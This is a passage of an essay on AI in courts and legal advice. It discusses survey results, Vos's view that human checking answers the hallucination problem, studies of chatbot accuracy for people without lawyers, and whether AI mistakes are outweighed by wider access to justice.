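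Public reactions to judges' use of AI vary. In a nationally representative survey of 2,246 people in Kenya, participants considered a judge's decision about equally legitimate whether a human or an AI clerk had prepared the legal analysis. In an American survey of 1,800 people, participants rated judges who used no AI highest and judges who relied on it entirely lowest. The researchers suggest that some groups who see the courts as biased may regard AI as a way to correct that bias.

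These people all judged imaginary cases, so they lost nothing by preferring the more careful procedure. A claimant in the ninth month of waiting for a trial might accept a summary to get an earlier date. A court could check this by asking litigants in its own pilots, before and after they learn the result.

### Vos's answer to the hallucination argument

Vos calls the usual argument about hallucinations "entirely flawed". He says a lawyer who files an invented case deserves punishment, whether the mistake came from a junior colleague or a language model. The first rule of using AI in legal work is that a human must check the output. Vos also warns against holding AI to a different standard from humans, who make mistakes too.

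Checking the AI's output is a good safeguard for lawyers, who know how to look up a case and face sanctions if they don't. It is a weaker safeguard for people without a lawyer. By April 2026, at least 37 British cases had come to light in which they had filed papers with invented citations. Francine Ryan and Liz Hardie put questions from a legal advice clinic to four chatbots, including ChatGPT, and found that only 13% of first answers were correct. A quarter were wrong about the law, and some left out time limits. Those chatbots are now years out of date and newer ones make far fewer mistakes, but people without a lawyer still find the remaining ones just as hard to spot.

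Three other studies in Sargeant's review explain why. In the Czech study, 70.1% of questions contained no facts about the person's situation, so even a perfect model would have had to ask for them. British participants in an experiment were more willing to act on legal advice from an AI than from a lawyer when they did not know who had written it. When Margaret Hagan had 15 American adults use a chatbot to respond to a fictional eviction notice, their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, although it had invented cases and referred people to organisations in the wrong place. Seven of the 15 planned to check what it told them.

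An institution can check a chatbot's answers for the public, but this takes a lot of work. People's Law School, a charity in British Columbia, has lawyers review the conversations of its chatbot Beagle+. It reports that accuracy rose from about 70% on 42 difficult test questions to over 99% in 5,300 reviewed conversations. Ordinary conversations are probably easier than the test, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Alaska's courts built a chatbot for inheritance cases and first tested it on 91 questions, but cut the test to 16 because reviewing the answers took more work than the team could sustain.

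Vos's answer to hallucinations, human checking, is weakest in the default cases that make up most of the work in debt courts. A clerk or judge there has a few minutes to check each file, and Vos himself expects time pressure to make judges approve machine-made decisions in bulk. If he is right, he cannot rely on human checking to deal with hallucinations in those courts.

### AI mistakes and the alternatives

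Vos's call for one standard for humans and machines is more convincing. The risk of an AI mistake has to be compared with what happens without AI, which differs from case to case.

In an invented example, 100 people each have a valid claim for a £600 refund. Without AI, 20 of them sue and 16 win, while the other 80 make no claim. With a chatbot's help, 50 sue, but mistakes in the drafts reduce the success rate from 80% to 70%, so 35 win. Two of the original 20 lose because of the AI, and 21 people who would have done nothing get their money. Most people would call that wider access, though the two who lost because of the AI would not. If the chatbot also encouraged 100 people with bad claims to sue, their opponents would bear much of the burden.

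In the Los Angeles audit, 4% of the default judgments had a defect that should have blocked them but that the court's hurried review missed. A tool that sometimes overlooks defects could still catch some of these, provided that staff look at the evidence and do not treat the tool's "Satisfied" as final. The case for AI assistance is strongest where human review is hurried, although the tool will make mistakes and more staff time would also help.

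The alternative to AI assistance is better in a contested small claim, where, after a long wait, a judge will listen to both sides for about an hour. An AI draft that leaves out Nowak's letter could cost her £220, and its speed would help her little, since a defendant can usually wait. A customer waiting for a refund has more to gain from speed. Courts could help both without having AI recommend who should win. The uses of AI with the widest support in the Law Society's report are checking that filings are complete, sending cases to the right place and scheduling hearings.
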